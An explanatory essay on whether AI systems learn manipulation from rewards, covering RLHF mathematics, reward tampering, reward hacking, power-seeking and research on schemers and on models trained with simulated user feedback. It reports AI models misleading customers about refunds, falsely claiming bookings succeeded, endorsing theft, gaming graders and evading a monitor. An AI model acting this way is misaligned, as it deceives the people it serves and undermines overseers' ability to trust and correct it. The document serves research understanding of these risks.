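# Whether AI systems learn from successful manipulation, and what reinforces it

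## What it means for an AI system to learn from a successful attempt

AI systems sometimes change what people do by flattering, misleading or pressuring them. For example, a customer tells an online shop's chatbot that her new headphones crackle and that she may return them. The chatbot replies that refunds take six weeks, when they take five days, and that the crackle normally wears off, which is also false. It adds that few buyers give up such a good price. She keeps the headphones and rates the chat five stars. Whether a success like this makes an AI system more likely to do the same thing again depends on how a company built and trained that system.

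In a similar case, researchers gave several models a simulated vending-machine business to run for one year, with the instruction to maximise the closing bank balance. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ended with $8,017, well ahead of its rivals. BusinessDay's *Claude Opus 4.6 outperforms peers in business simulation* describes part of its method: the model promised a refund for an expired chocolate bar, withheld it, and later wrote approvingly of the hundreds of dollars it had saved through "refund avoidance". This doesn't show whether the success changed the model's later behaviour, because a model can mislead someone, and even note that it paid off, without carrying anything forward.

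### Weights, policies and rewards

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to score every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) based on the text so far. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure. Training means changing the weights. Between rounds of training, the weights and the text so far determine how likely each reply is, so one can describe the model as a policy, which is a rule that gives each possible reply a probability in each situation. For the chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far, and the line about six weeks is one of the possible replies.

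Reinforcement learning changes a policy by having it try actions and scoring the results. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains this with a thermostat that at first switches the heater on and off at random. It receives one point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and none otherwise. Over many rounds, it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold. The points are the reward signal, and behaviour that earns them becomes more frequent without anyone having to define "cold" for the thermostat.

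Conversation has no thermometer, so developers turned to human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, they first train a model on sample questions and answers, so that it replies to a question instead of merely continuing the text. Next they collect people's judgements about which of several replies is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements as a single number. In the last step the first model writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring replies become likelier. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the starting policy. In symbols, training looks for the policy π that maximises

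E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y the reply, r its score and π_ref the starting policy. E stands for the average over prompts and replies, and KL for a measure of how far two sets of probabilities lie apart. The number β sets how much that distance costs.

The best policy under this rule multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A reply that starts at zero therefore stays at zero, whatever its score. Suppose the chatbot initially gives its misleading reply 2% of the time, and that this reply scores one point more than any other. Its share rises to 13% if β is 0.5 and to 53% if β is 0.25.

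In standard RLHF, the customer in the refund case plays no part. As Lambert describes the usual set-up, prompts come from a fixed dataset, the reply does not determine the next prompt, and the reward model gives one score to the whole reply. The score therefore reflects how the reply would look to the people who supplied the judgements, not the outcome of a real refund request. A false claim can still score well. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) mentions the possibility that language models sound authoritative when they are wrong because raters approved of that tone. But when a company trains on ratings or purchases from its own users, the person being influenced also supplies the score. Researchers call it feedback gaming when a system earns good ratings by influencing the rater instead of doing the task well.

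### Four routes from one success to later behaviour

The most direct way for a model to learn from a successful attempt is within the conversation itself, because the customer's answer becomes part of the text the model processes next. If she wavered at the mention of six weeks, the model may become more likely to press the same point in its next reply. This is in-context learning, a change in behaviour that comes from text in the model's current input, and researchers can study it without training anything.

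A chatbot with fixed weights and no memory keeps nothing from a conversation after it ends. Each new customer starts a new text, so even ten thousand successful attempts leave the model unchanged. Shkolnikov (2026) explains in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that the tokens processed so far determine the internal state of a standard model with fixed weights, and illustrates this with a guessing game. A user asks a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 in secret and reply only "DONE", then asks for the number. If the game is run many times with randomness only in the final answer, the answers can differ even though the model's state was identical in every game up to that point. No game therefore contained its own secret number. Because the model can't store anything outside the text, it also can't keep a tactic that worked on an earlier customer.

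Persistent memory is such a place. Many systems now save notes and read them again in later sessions. *Memento-Skills* (2026) describes this as a loop of reading from memory, acting, getting feedback and writing to memory. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) treats an agent as four changeable parts (model, memory, tools and workflow) and an update rule. The rule takes the current parts, the record of what the agent did and the feedback it received, and returns new parts. It can change the memory without changing the model. In the paper's example, a service agent links refunds with good ratings and starts to offer them unasked. Our chatbot might save the opposite note, that customers who hear about the six weeks tend to keep the goods. Anyone who finds the note can delete it, which may also stop the chatbot from using the tactic.

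In reinforcement learning on scored interactions, the company scores finished conversations, perhaps by star rating or by whether the customer withdrew her request, and uses the scores to adjust the model's weights. Every copy of the updated model is then slightly more likely to use the tactic. This tendency is spread across billions of weights, and no such note records it.

The remaining route, later training on logged transcripts, can look harmless because it doesn't require a reinforcement learning algorithm. The company picks out the conversations that went well and trains the next model to imitate them. Lambert describes a close relative, rejection sampling, as the most basic RLHF technique. A reward model filters candidate replies, and the language model then trains on those that pass. A team that keeps only five-star chats does much the same, with customer ratings as the filter. If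 the team keeps every chat, the next model may still reproduce the six-week line, but it would copy the failures too, which is imitation rather than learning from success. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar pressure in recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts or videos people see. Repeated retraining and tuning might push these systems towards manipulative strategies that raise long-term profits, even if each round of training optimises only a short-term measure.

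### What has to hold for the tactic to spread

Whichever route is in play, the refund tactic becomes more common only if four conditions hold together.

1. The behaviour occurs at least sometimes.
2. Its success raises a score, or is visible as success to whatever process does the updating.
3. The update changes something that lasts, either the weights or a memory that the system will read again.
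4. The change carries over to new situations, such as other customers, other products or other ways of asking for a refund.

Occurrence is probably the easiest condition to satisfy. Training text includes novels and other writing in which people manipulate each other, and Carroll and colleagues regard imitation of such text as the simplest way for manipulation to arise in a language model. But the tactic has to appear during training, and not only when a researcher asks for it, because a success that never happens in training cannot receive a score.

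It is much less certain whether a successful attempt affects the score used in training. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. Some participants talked with a Gemini 3 Pro model that was told to use manipulative cues towards a hidden goal. Others talked with a version that had the hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and a control group read information cards. The studies measured changes in belief and whether people would commit money. How often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how well it succeeded. Reinforcement strengthens behaviour that scores well, regardless of effort, so a chatbot that tries to make users feel guilty in half its chats and gains nothing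 by it should not learn to do so more often as a result.

The number a company records doesn't always show whether a customer changed her mind. A customer who gives in and resents it may leave two stars. Her giving in counts against the tactic if the reward signal is star ratings, but in its favour if the signal is avoided refunds. Even a reward that clearly favours manipulation may not produce it. Carroll and colleagues list some reasons: too little data or training, too small a model, or optimisation that settles on another strategy that scores fairly well.

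Lasting change and carry-over fail for more ordinary reasons. The change doesn't last if an engineer clears the memory every night. It doesn't carry over if the training chats were all about headphones and the model learns to mention six weeks only to people with headphones.

### What counts as manipulation

Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation using four features: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward in training. For example, it has an incentive to mislead the customer if avoiding refunds raises its score. It has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. They discuss several tests for harm, one of which is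 whether the person would have been better off on balance without the action. The headphone customer is worse off by the price of a working pair, and she does not know that the system was trying to influence her.

None of the four is easy to establish. A system may have the incentive and never act on it. Harm requires a judgement about which changes in a person are bad, since some influence is wanted, and a tutoring program that had no influence on what pupils believe would be useless. Covertness raises the question of what the person must be unaware of. Carroll and colleagues would say that someone who sees the influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they do not. By contrast, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that a recital of the Act also covers people who notice a manipulative technique but cannot resist it.

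More recent work focuses on how the influence operates. Akbulut and colleagues class manipulation as persuasion that circumvents or degrades a person's capacity to reason, which they count as a harm in itself even when the attempt fails. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) likewise points to weaknesses in how people make judgements, and describes manipulation as often covert. These accounts have enough in common to treat manipulation as influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses, rather than by giving them good reasons. It need not involve a lie. Carroll and colleagues give the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about real recent crashes.

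### Why intent is hard to establish

Carroll and colleagues discuss one formal definition of intent. Roughly, a system intended an action if it performed the action, had alternatives, and could expect no better result from any of them, given its own world model and goals. This definition is hard to apply to a language model because nobody can read its world model or goals directly from its weights.

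Behaviour alone is poor evidence that a system chose a deception for its effect. Shkolnikov imagines a program that tosses one coin to decide whether it will trade on inside information and another to decide whether it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time it announces a trade and a cover-up, but nothing in the program selects the cover-up for its effect on anybody. With language models, the deceptive strategy may also come from the prompt. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) notes that attributing intentions to a model is contested because it has no single identity and can play many roles on request. The same doubt applies to the vending-machine run, because the researchers supplied the aim of maximising the balance.

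Carroll and colleagues point out that if intent is dropped altogether, a system that stumbles once into a misleading reply while trying things at random would count as a manipulator. Lawmakers have partly accepted this consequence. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* reproduce, bans certain manipulative techniques that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour. The ban also requires actual or likely significant harm, so it would probably not cover trivial cases. Rewards in training also depend on effects, and none of the four conditions requires the system to intend anything.

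### A tactic or a goal

Intent becomes relevant again when the question is what the system has learned. The chatbot may have learned a specific tactic, telling customers who mention a refund that it takes six weeks. Or it may have learned a goal of influencing customers, so that it picks whatever will work on this one. Either would produce the same headphone conversation.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play. The dog may be trying to plant a false belief in its owner, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. They suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it is probably acting on a conditioned response. The chatbot could be tested similarly with a customer who already knows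 that refunds take five days. If the chatbot still says six weeks, that suggests it has learned a tactic. If it drops the claim and tries flattery, the case for something more like a goal is stronger, though a model with many reflexes could do the same.

Training results are often ambiguous in this way. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained by reinforcement learning to summarise loan applications. The reward favoured applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any open mention of nationality. The model came to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It might have planned the concealment, or it might have had a reflex to write harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues lean towards the reflex explanation because the training was so narrow, but say that only further investigation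 could settle the question.

The difference between learning a tactic and learning a goal matters most for where the behaviour appears next. A refund tactic should appear mainly in refund conversations, and retraining on those conversations may well remove it. A goal of influence could affect behaviour wherever influence is possible, including over the people who rate and retrain the system. A broad habit, such as telling people what they want to hear, can also appear in many settings, so wide spread does not prove a goal. Researchers therefore often use the term "influence-seeking behaviour" for behaviour that gains or keeps influence over people, resources or the system's own training, whether or not a goal causes it.

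## Theory: when reward favours influence over the person who gives it

A short calculation shows how a reward can spread the refund tactic, at least in a simplified case. Many reinforcement learning algorithms build on the policy gradient. With x, y and r standing for prompt, reply and score as before, each update moves the model's weights w in the direction

∇J(w) = E[r(x, y) · ∇ log π_w(y | x)]

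Here J is the average score, and ∇ log π_w(y | x) is the change in the weights that would make the written reply more likely. The score sets the size of the step, and replies the model never writes contribute nothing. Programmers usually subtract a typical score first, so that replies with below-average scores become rarer.

Suppose the chatbot has only two possible replies to a refund request, an honest one that scores 0.5 and a manipulative one that scores 0.9, and it starts out giving the manipulative one 1% of the time. In the simplest model, which has one adjustable number per reply, the average push towards manipulation is p(1 − p) × 0.4, where p is the current share of manipulative replies. The push is about 0.004 at the start and 0.1 when p reaches 50%, roughly 25 times as large. Manipulation therefore spreads slowly while it is rare and then quickly, so a developer who checks only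 early in training may see almost none of it.

### Where training ends up

With no penalty for drifting from the starting model, the manipulative share would keep rising towards 100%, because 0.9 is more than 0.5. The penalty in the RLHF objective halts it earlier. In symbols, the best policy described earlier is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) does the rescaling. The derivation is short. For one prompt, the objective is the sum over replies of π(y | x) · [r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))]. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one reply to another cannot raise this sum, so the bracket must have the same value for every reply. Solving for π gives the formula.

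Dividing the formula for one reply by the formula for another cancels Z(x), so training multiplies the odds of manipulation by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between the two scores. In the example, the gap is 0.4 and the starting odds are 1 to 99.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Final share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 7% |
| 0.1 | 55 | 36% |
| 0.05 | 2,981 | 97% |

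Nobody has to change what the reward favours to get from the top row to the bottom one. A weaker penalty is enough.

No score can raise a starting share of exactly zero, but such a share is unusual in a language model, so very rare replies matter more in practice. If the manipulative reply started at one in 100,000, its optimal share at β = 0.05 would be about 3%. But a run of 10,000 samples has a 90% chance of not including that reply, in which case training cannot reinforce it.

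### When only a few people reward manipulation

The headphone customer gave five stars, but most customers may react differently. Suppose 2% of users score manipulation at 0.9, the other 98% score it at 0.1, and everyone scores honesty at 0.5. A chatbot then averages 0.116 if it manipulates everybody, 0.500 if it manipulates nobody, and 0.508 if it manipulates only the 2%. An engineer who watched the average would see the targeted version score less than 2% higher than the honest one.

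The tiny average gain from manipulation doesn't prevent it, because the optimum applies to each prompt separately. If the conversation reveals that a user belongs to the 2%, manipulation rises to 36% with her at β = 0.1, the same rate as if all users were like her. With everyone else it falls to about 0.02%. Being rare therefore protects these users only if the model can't tell them from others, since manipulation then has an expected score of 0.116 with every user and nearly disappears.

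With these scores, manipulation is expected to score higher than honesty only when the user is more likely than not to be one of the 2%. The starting odds of that are 1 to 49, so a partial clue makes manipulation the higher-scoring choice only if it is more than 49 times as common among susceptible users as among the rest. A customer's statement that she always gives in to salespeople may be a strong enough clue, but a hesitant tone probably isn't.

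Real training also differs from the formula because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. At the start, only one conversation in 5,000 pairs a manipulative reply with a susceptible user, while 49 times as many pair one with a user who dislikes it. Early updates may therefore suppress the tactic for everybody before the model has learned to tell users apart. Only experiments can show how often this happens, but some models trained on simulated users did target a 2% minority.

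### When the reply changes the judge

In these examples the users' scores are fixed, and the system only has to learn what each user rewards. But a conversation can also change how a person scores. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) treats this as part of a wider problem, in which an agent gains reward by acting on the process that produces the reward instead of doing the task. The paper analyses the problem with causal influence diagrams, where squares represent the agent's decisions, circles represent facts about the world, diamonds represent rewards, and arrows represent possible causes. An agent has an instrumental goal to bring something about if it can do so and doing so raises its reward. This requires a path of arrows in the diagram from a decision, through that thing, to a reward.

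Everitt and colleagues use a running example in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a small grid. The user wants diamonds, but someone has mistakenly set the reward function to reward rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the setting. The agent can also avoid the user and step on two tiles that change the settings directly. An agent that maximises the reward it observes will set the reward for both rocks and diamonds to +1 and then collect both. Everitt and colleagues call this reward function tampering, a term that also covers feedback tampering, in which the agent interferes with the human input that trains the reward function.

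The refund chatbot's reply can affect the customer's star rating by changing what she believes about refunds. Everitt and colleagues mention a similar hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more likes, which would mean they already tamper with their reward process.

The diagrams can rule out an incentive, because without a path the agent has nothing to gain by that route, but they cannot establish one. Even if a path exists, the effect along it may be zero, as it would be if customers rated only the chatbot's speed. Everitt and colleagues use the method mainly to design objectives that remove the incentive.

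*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models how the person giving the reward can change. At each step the person is in a cognitive state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions and determines the score R_θ. The system's action affects both the world and θ. The same action can then earn different scores from different versions of one person, and whoever designs the training has to choose, knowingly or not, which version's scores to use.

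They illustrate the choice with Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him the right content. Bob scores the first such item at −100, but once converted he scores each further item at +100. Suppose the system's reward at each step is the score Bob gives at that moment, which is roughly how recommender systems trained on clicks work. The total is then −100 after one step, zero after two and +100 after three, so the best policy over three or more steps always converts him.

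If reward depends only on Bob's final opinion, a system gets more reward by converting him, even in a single step. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to this because annotators judge a reply after reading it. They can prefer a reply because it flatters them or leaves out inconvenient information.

Letting Bob's original preferences decide removes the direct incentive to change the scorer, but it creates other problems. If developers recorded Bob's preferences while he was a conspiracy theorist, the best policy keeps him a conspiracy theorist and pulls him back if he recovers. In another of their examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. A system that maximises scores based on his original preferences persuades him to become one, and he then hates that life.

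Carroll and colleagues define influence neutrally, as any difference from how the person's reward function would have developed if the system had done nothing, so their model doesn't imply that Bob's conversion is bad. They point out that the same numbers, with a different story, could describe influence that most people would welcome. Each of the eight objectives they compare either leaves some incentive for unwanted influence or risks making the system too cautious to be useful.

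### How far ahead the reward looks

The outcome in Bob's case depends on the optimisation horizon, the number of steps over which training adds up rewards. Earlier writers disagreed about whether a short or a long horizon was safer, and Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence learnable. If a strategy needs ten messages to work, a system trained on the score of each message alone can't learn it. Extra time also lets later rewards outweigh an early loss, as they do with the −100 in Bob's case. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for cases with two possible reward functions and a deterministic, one-way switch between them, where each step is scored by the reward function the person has at the time. If the average reward per step after the switch can exceed the best average available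 without it, then every optimal policy causes the switch when the horizon is long enough.

A long horizon also has an opposing effect, because it takes delayed losses of reward into account. Clickbait is the best choice if only the next click matters, but it may no longer be once a disappointed user's later visits count too. Carroll and colleagues report that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

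No time horizon for the reward removes every incentive to influence people. For the refund chatbot, a score at the end of each chat favours the lie about six weeks. A score based on two years of purchases might count against the lie, but only if customers find out and leave. That score would also favour slower methods, such as making customers feel attached to the chatbot.

### Incentives that the training method hides

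Developers may also choose a short horizon and get a longer one by accident. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study how this happens in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. For example, a news recommender can become more accurate by predicting its readers better, or by changing its readership so that it is easier to predict. They call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the learner would tend to acquire the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and hidden if it is present but not revealed.

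In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting gains it half a point now but loses it one point at the next step. The researchers told the agent to count only the current reward, so it should defect, and simple policy-gradient learners did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, though nobody had changed the reward or told any learner to look ahead. The selection step favoured learners whose earlier choices had left them in a good position.

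Population-based training revealed the incentive even when selection took place after every step, so looking further ahead is not the only mechanism. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it tends to be receiving the benefit when learners are compared. Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of each action's value, can pick up the same correlation without outer selection. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time.

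They also simulated a news site on which showing an article always raises the reader's interest in its topic. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate and made readers' interests shift faster and further. Compared with recommenders trained without this method, only learners with more than 60% accuracy caused extra drift, while weaker ones caused less. Because the simulation assumed that articles shift readers' interests, the result concerns the learning method, not the susceptibility of real readers.

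A company can set up the same kind of outer loop without a special algorithm. For example, it could train five versions of its chatbot on scores for single replies, release all five, and each month keep the version whose customers return most often.

### Why a better score is hard to find

One response is to look for a score that never rewards the wrong thing. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when such a score exists. They call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the expected total of one and lowers that of the other. If one is the true reward and the other a substitute, optimising the substitute could reduce the true reward.

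Their cleaning robot example shows how easily this happens. Suppose an owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at one point each. A substitute reward that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because whenever it scores one set of clean rooms above another, the first set is worth at least as much to the owner. A substitute that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, even though the owner would rather have the two clean rooms.

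The result is much stricter for agents that can mix their actions in any proportion. Two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so each reward function increases in a single direction across the space of these frequencies. Unless the two directions are the same, some small change in policy increases one reward and decreases the other. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't help, since small changes are still possible among them. If the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, the list may not include the policy that a harmful change would produce, and useful unhackable substitutes always exist.

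A language model's probabilities vary continuously, so it resembles the stricter case. Unless star ratings rank every possible behaviour just as customers' real interests do, some adjustment to the chatbot would raise its ratings and leave customers worse off. The theorem doesn't show that training would find this adjustment, or that the adjustment would involve manipulation. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts disagreements over behaviour that training is unlikely to produce. For example, a robot that solved climate change while neglecting the dishes would get a poor dishwashing score, but it is unlikely to learn to do this while being trained to wash dishes.

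They also wrote in 2022 that developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice, but that is now out of date. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current systems as routinely writing expected test answers into their code, training on the test set and playing down problems to score well.

### From a rewarded tactic to a drive for influence

Training scores replies, not the reasons behind them, so the formulas above cannot show whether the chatbot learns a tactic or a goal. To predict which it learns, people have to argue about which kind of policy is more common, which is easier to reach by small changes, and which does better in unfamiliar situations.

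In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) argues that influence-seeking may be common. Machine learning searches through many policies and keeps those that score well. Once policies understand the world well enough, those that seek influence will score well, because doing well in training is a good way to gain it. And many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, whereas the goal its developers intended is a narrow target.

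Christiano also acknowledges that training may arrive at roughly the right policy before influence-seeking is sophisticated enough to earn good scores, because training modifies successful policies a little at a time. But he adds that at a later stage, a slightly stronger tendency to seek influence might improve the score as much as a slightly better grasp of the goal. He writes "I don't know" about how often training would encounter influence-seeking policies, though he finds it very plausible that they would appear by default.

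"Influence" here means more than persuasion. Christiano meant patterns that increase their own power and numbers, and so persist unless someone removes them. A commenter on the post objected to a Vox article that read him as describing machines that are good at influencing people.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Turner and colleagues, gives some mathematical support to the claim that many goals lead to influence. It measures power roughly as how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over many possible reward functions. For example, suppose one door leads to three possible final outcomes and another leads to only one. If the rewards of all four come from the same random process, the best outcome is behind the first door three times out of four. Optimal agents will therefore usually choose the first door, which leaves more options open. Being switched off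 is like the second door. As Skalse and colleagues summarise the theorem, optimal policies tend to seek power in most environments and for most reward functions.

An appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* describes an exception even within this setting, a small environment where one action leads to more power than another (3/4 against 2/3 on the paper's measure) but is less likely to be optimal, because gaining power can be a detour. The larger problem is that the theorem concerns perfectly optimal policies for randomly drawn rewards. Developers don't draw their rewards at random, and training seldom reaches the optimum. A chatbot that can only write replies about refunds may also have few options.

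*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it, and that an agent trained on reward need not come to want it, though many people had assumed it would. Suppose a person presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in the bin. The presses strengthen the computations that recognise rubbish and grasp it. The robot may later learn that the button controls its training and still have no reason to press it, because its training has never strengthened plans to do so.

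Turner replies to the objection that training selects for high reward by arguing that it selects equally for everything that goes along with high reward. For example, if the goal in every training level is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced people who mostly want other things. On this view, five-star ratings would teach the refund chatbot to mention six weeks but not to care about stars.

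In the comments, Christiano disagreed. He argued that if a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to earn more reward than trying to complete the task, so training should gradually select for the first approach. Steve Byrnes, another researcher, argued that exploration may be incomplete, because a system that has already come to favour the task may avoid the experiences that would teach it to favour reward. Christiano thought this could work only if reward and task completion matched perfectly in practice.

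Lukas Finnveden added a case close to manipulation, in which a system trained with human feedback may almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will score highly. The disagreement is then about whether many small advantages add up before the system's other habits become fixed. In the formula for the optimum, an advantage of 0.02 at β = 0.05 multiplies the odds by only 1.5, so a moderate penalty would hold back a small advantage but not a large one.

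Turner wrote mainly about agents that learn from scratch, and noted that he had not analysed how pretraining a language model changes the starting point. This is a serious gap for chatbots, because their pretraining text contains a great deal about ratings, reviewers and exams. From the start of reinforcement learning, they can therefore reason about what an assessor wants, and reward can strengthen that reasoning.

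### Which motives training selects

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, allow for both positions. They treat a model as a collection of patterns, each of which makes certain actions more likely in certain contexts, and ask which patterns cause behaviour that leads training to strengthen them. Quite different motives can earn equally high scores. The refund chatbot might have a mix of habits that together earn top marks. It might aim at the score itself, or at whatever lets its present tendencies keep shaping behaviour after deployment, which Mallen and Shlegeris call influence-seeking. Or it might be what they call a schemer, a model that has some unrelated long-term goal and scores well only so that developers will deploy it.

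A patchwork of habits is enough to score well if developers use only a handful of reward functions. In more varied training, the model often meets situations its habits don't cover, and a general motive then has the advantage. But models don't always learn high-scoring behaviour. Mallen and Shlegeris think that many current models finish training without learning certain kinds of reward hacking that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them.

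Checks by developers also select among motives. A developer can credibly offer a model a high score for doing something harmful or useless. A model that aims at the score accepts, while one that aims at lasting influence declines because accepting would prompt the developer to retrain it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns that training away the motives that are easy to notice may therefore leave influence-seekers or schemers, which are harder to remove. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges a large omission in the whole approach, which doesn't cover how a model's motives might change when the model reflects on them.

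Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) provide some direct evidence on reward as a goal in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They examined snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each snapshot on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. They then gave both copies coding tasks that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. If what graders reward has no effect on the model's behaviour, the two copies should behave alike.

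The late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time when they said it rewards honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose during the run, while the balance among the other parties changed comparatively little.

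More reinforcement learning made the model's behaviour depend more on its beliefs about the grader, which counts against the strongest reading of Turner's argument. This result does not show a drive for influence, because a model can do what a grader rewards without trying to change what the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues measure whether behaviour follows beliefs about the grader, and their definition deliberately covers both a model that treats approval as an end and one that uses it to protect some other aim. They add that the tendency can depend on context, so a model may reason about graders in programming tasks but not in ordinary chat.

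The motive a model has after training may depend heavily on the one it had before. In *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model to have certain traits, after which it behaved differently when it believed it was being supervised. They then applied reinforcement learning with a reward for complying with company policy, which did not favour scheming. The dependence on supervision grew stronger, and so did the model's reasoning about oversight. An automated judge sorted the reasoning behind compliant behaviour into motives, such as following the policy or avoiding shutdown. Training tended to amplify whichever motive was most common at the start. Only policy-following carried over to situations without monitoring.

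The policy gradient has a similar bias. If two replies earn the same above-average score, the more common one is reinforced more in total because the model writes it more often. If the same holds for motives, two companies could train chatbots on identical star ratings and get different results. Both chatbots would learn the six-week line, but one would acquire a sales habit while the other would get better at using customers for whatever purpose it already had.

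## Training experiments with simulated users and audiences

Experiments are needed to find out whether a polite, safety-trained chatbot would learn the six-week line from its ratings at all. Testing this on real customers could mislead thousands of them, so researchers have mostly used other language models to play the customers, patients or voters. A simulated user is cheap to run, can't be harmed and can rate thousands of replies in a day. But its ratings depend on its instructions and training, which makes the results harder to apply to people.

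### Thumbs up from a simulated user

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, in a setup that imitated a company repeatedly retraining its chatbot on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In each round, the model had 160 conversations in each simulated scenario, such as talking to users with a gambling problem. A second language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers marked the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, and discarded the rest. They then updated the model's weights with Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples and doesn't need two replies to the same message. The updated model produced the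 conversations for the next round.

In the therapy setting, users described a problem such as drinking, gambling or theft, and the model learned to give the approval that the simulated raters wanted. One user, a pharmacist with a lottery habit, was thinking of taking medicine from her pharmacy to sell. The trained model called the plan clever, described the theft as borrowing and suggested how to keep anyone from noticing.

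In the booking setting, the user wanted a flight, a hotel room, a restaurant table or event tickets. The chatbot's booking tool always returned an error, which the user couldn't see, and users gave low ratings to replies that mentioned the error. After training, the model often claimed falsely that the booking had succeeded. At other times it raised doubts about whether the user really wanted to go, or kept asking for details as if it had never tried to book. Like the headphone customer, the user couldn't check the claim when rating the reply.

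Users in the advice setting were unsure whether to try something risky, such as online gambling or skipping their medication. After the chatbot replied, another model estimated the probability that the user would go ahead, and the simulation used that probability to decide the outcome at random. Users who went ahead enjoyed it and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users took the risk. It got higher ratings by changing what users did, rather than by approving of what they already wanted, as in the therapy setting.

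The fourth setting consisted of political questions from liberals, conservatives, socialists and supporters of the alt-right. The starting model already tended to agree with the user, and training extended this to the most extreme views. Apart from this tendency and some of its advice on risky actions, the starting model had behaved almost entirely properly, but harmful replies became common within a few rounds of training.

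Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion weights. They also got similar results, though more slowly and less reliably, with a method that only imitates the best-rated conversations, so the effect doesn't depend on a particular reinforcement learning algorithm. This method resembles a company training its next model on chats that went well.

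Some of what the models learned carried over to other situations. They behaved the same way on topics the researchers had held back from training, and a model trained only to give advice on risky actions consistently lied about bookings. The models learned more than a narrow tactic, but a broad habit of pleasing users would explain these results as well as a goal would.

### Targeting two users in a hundred

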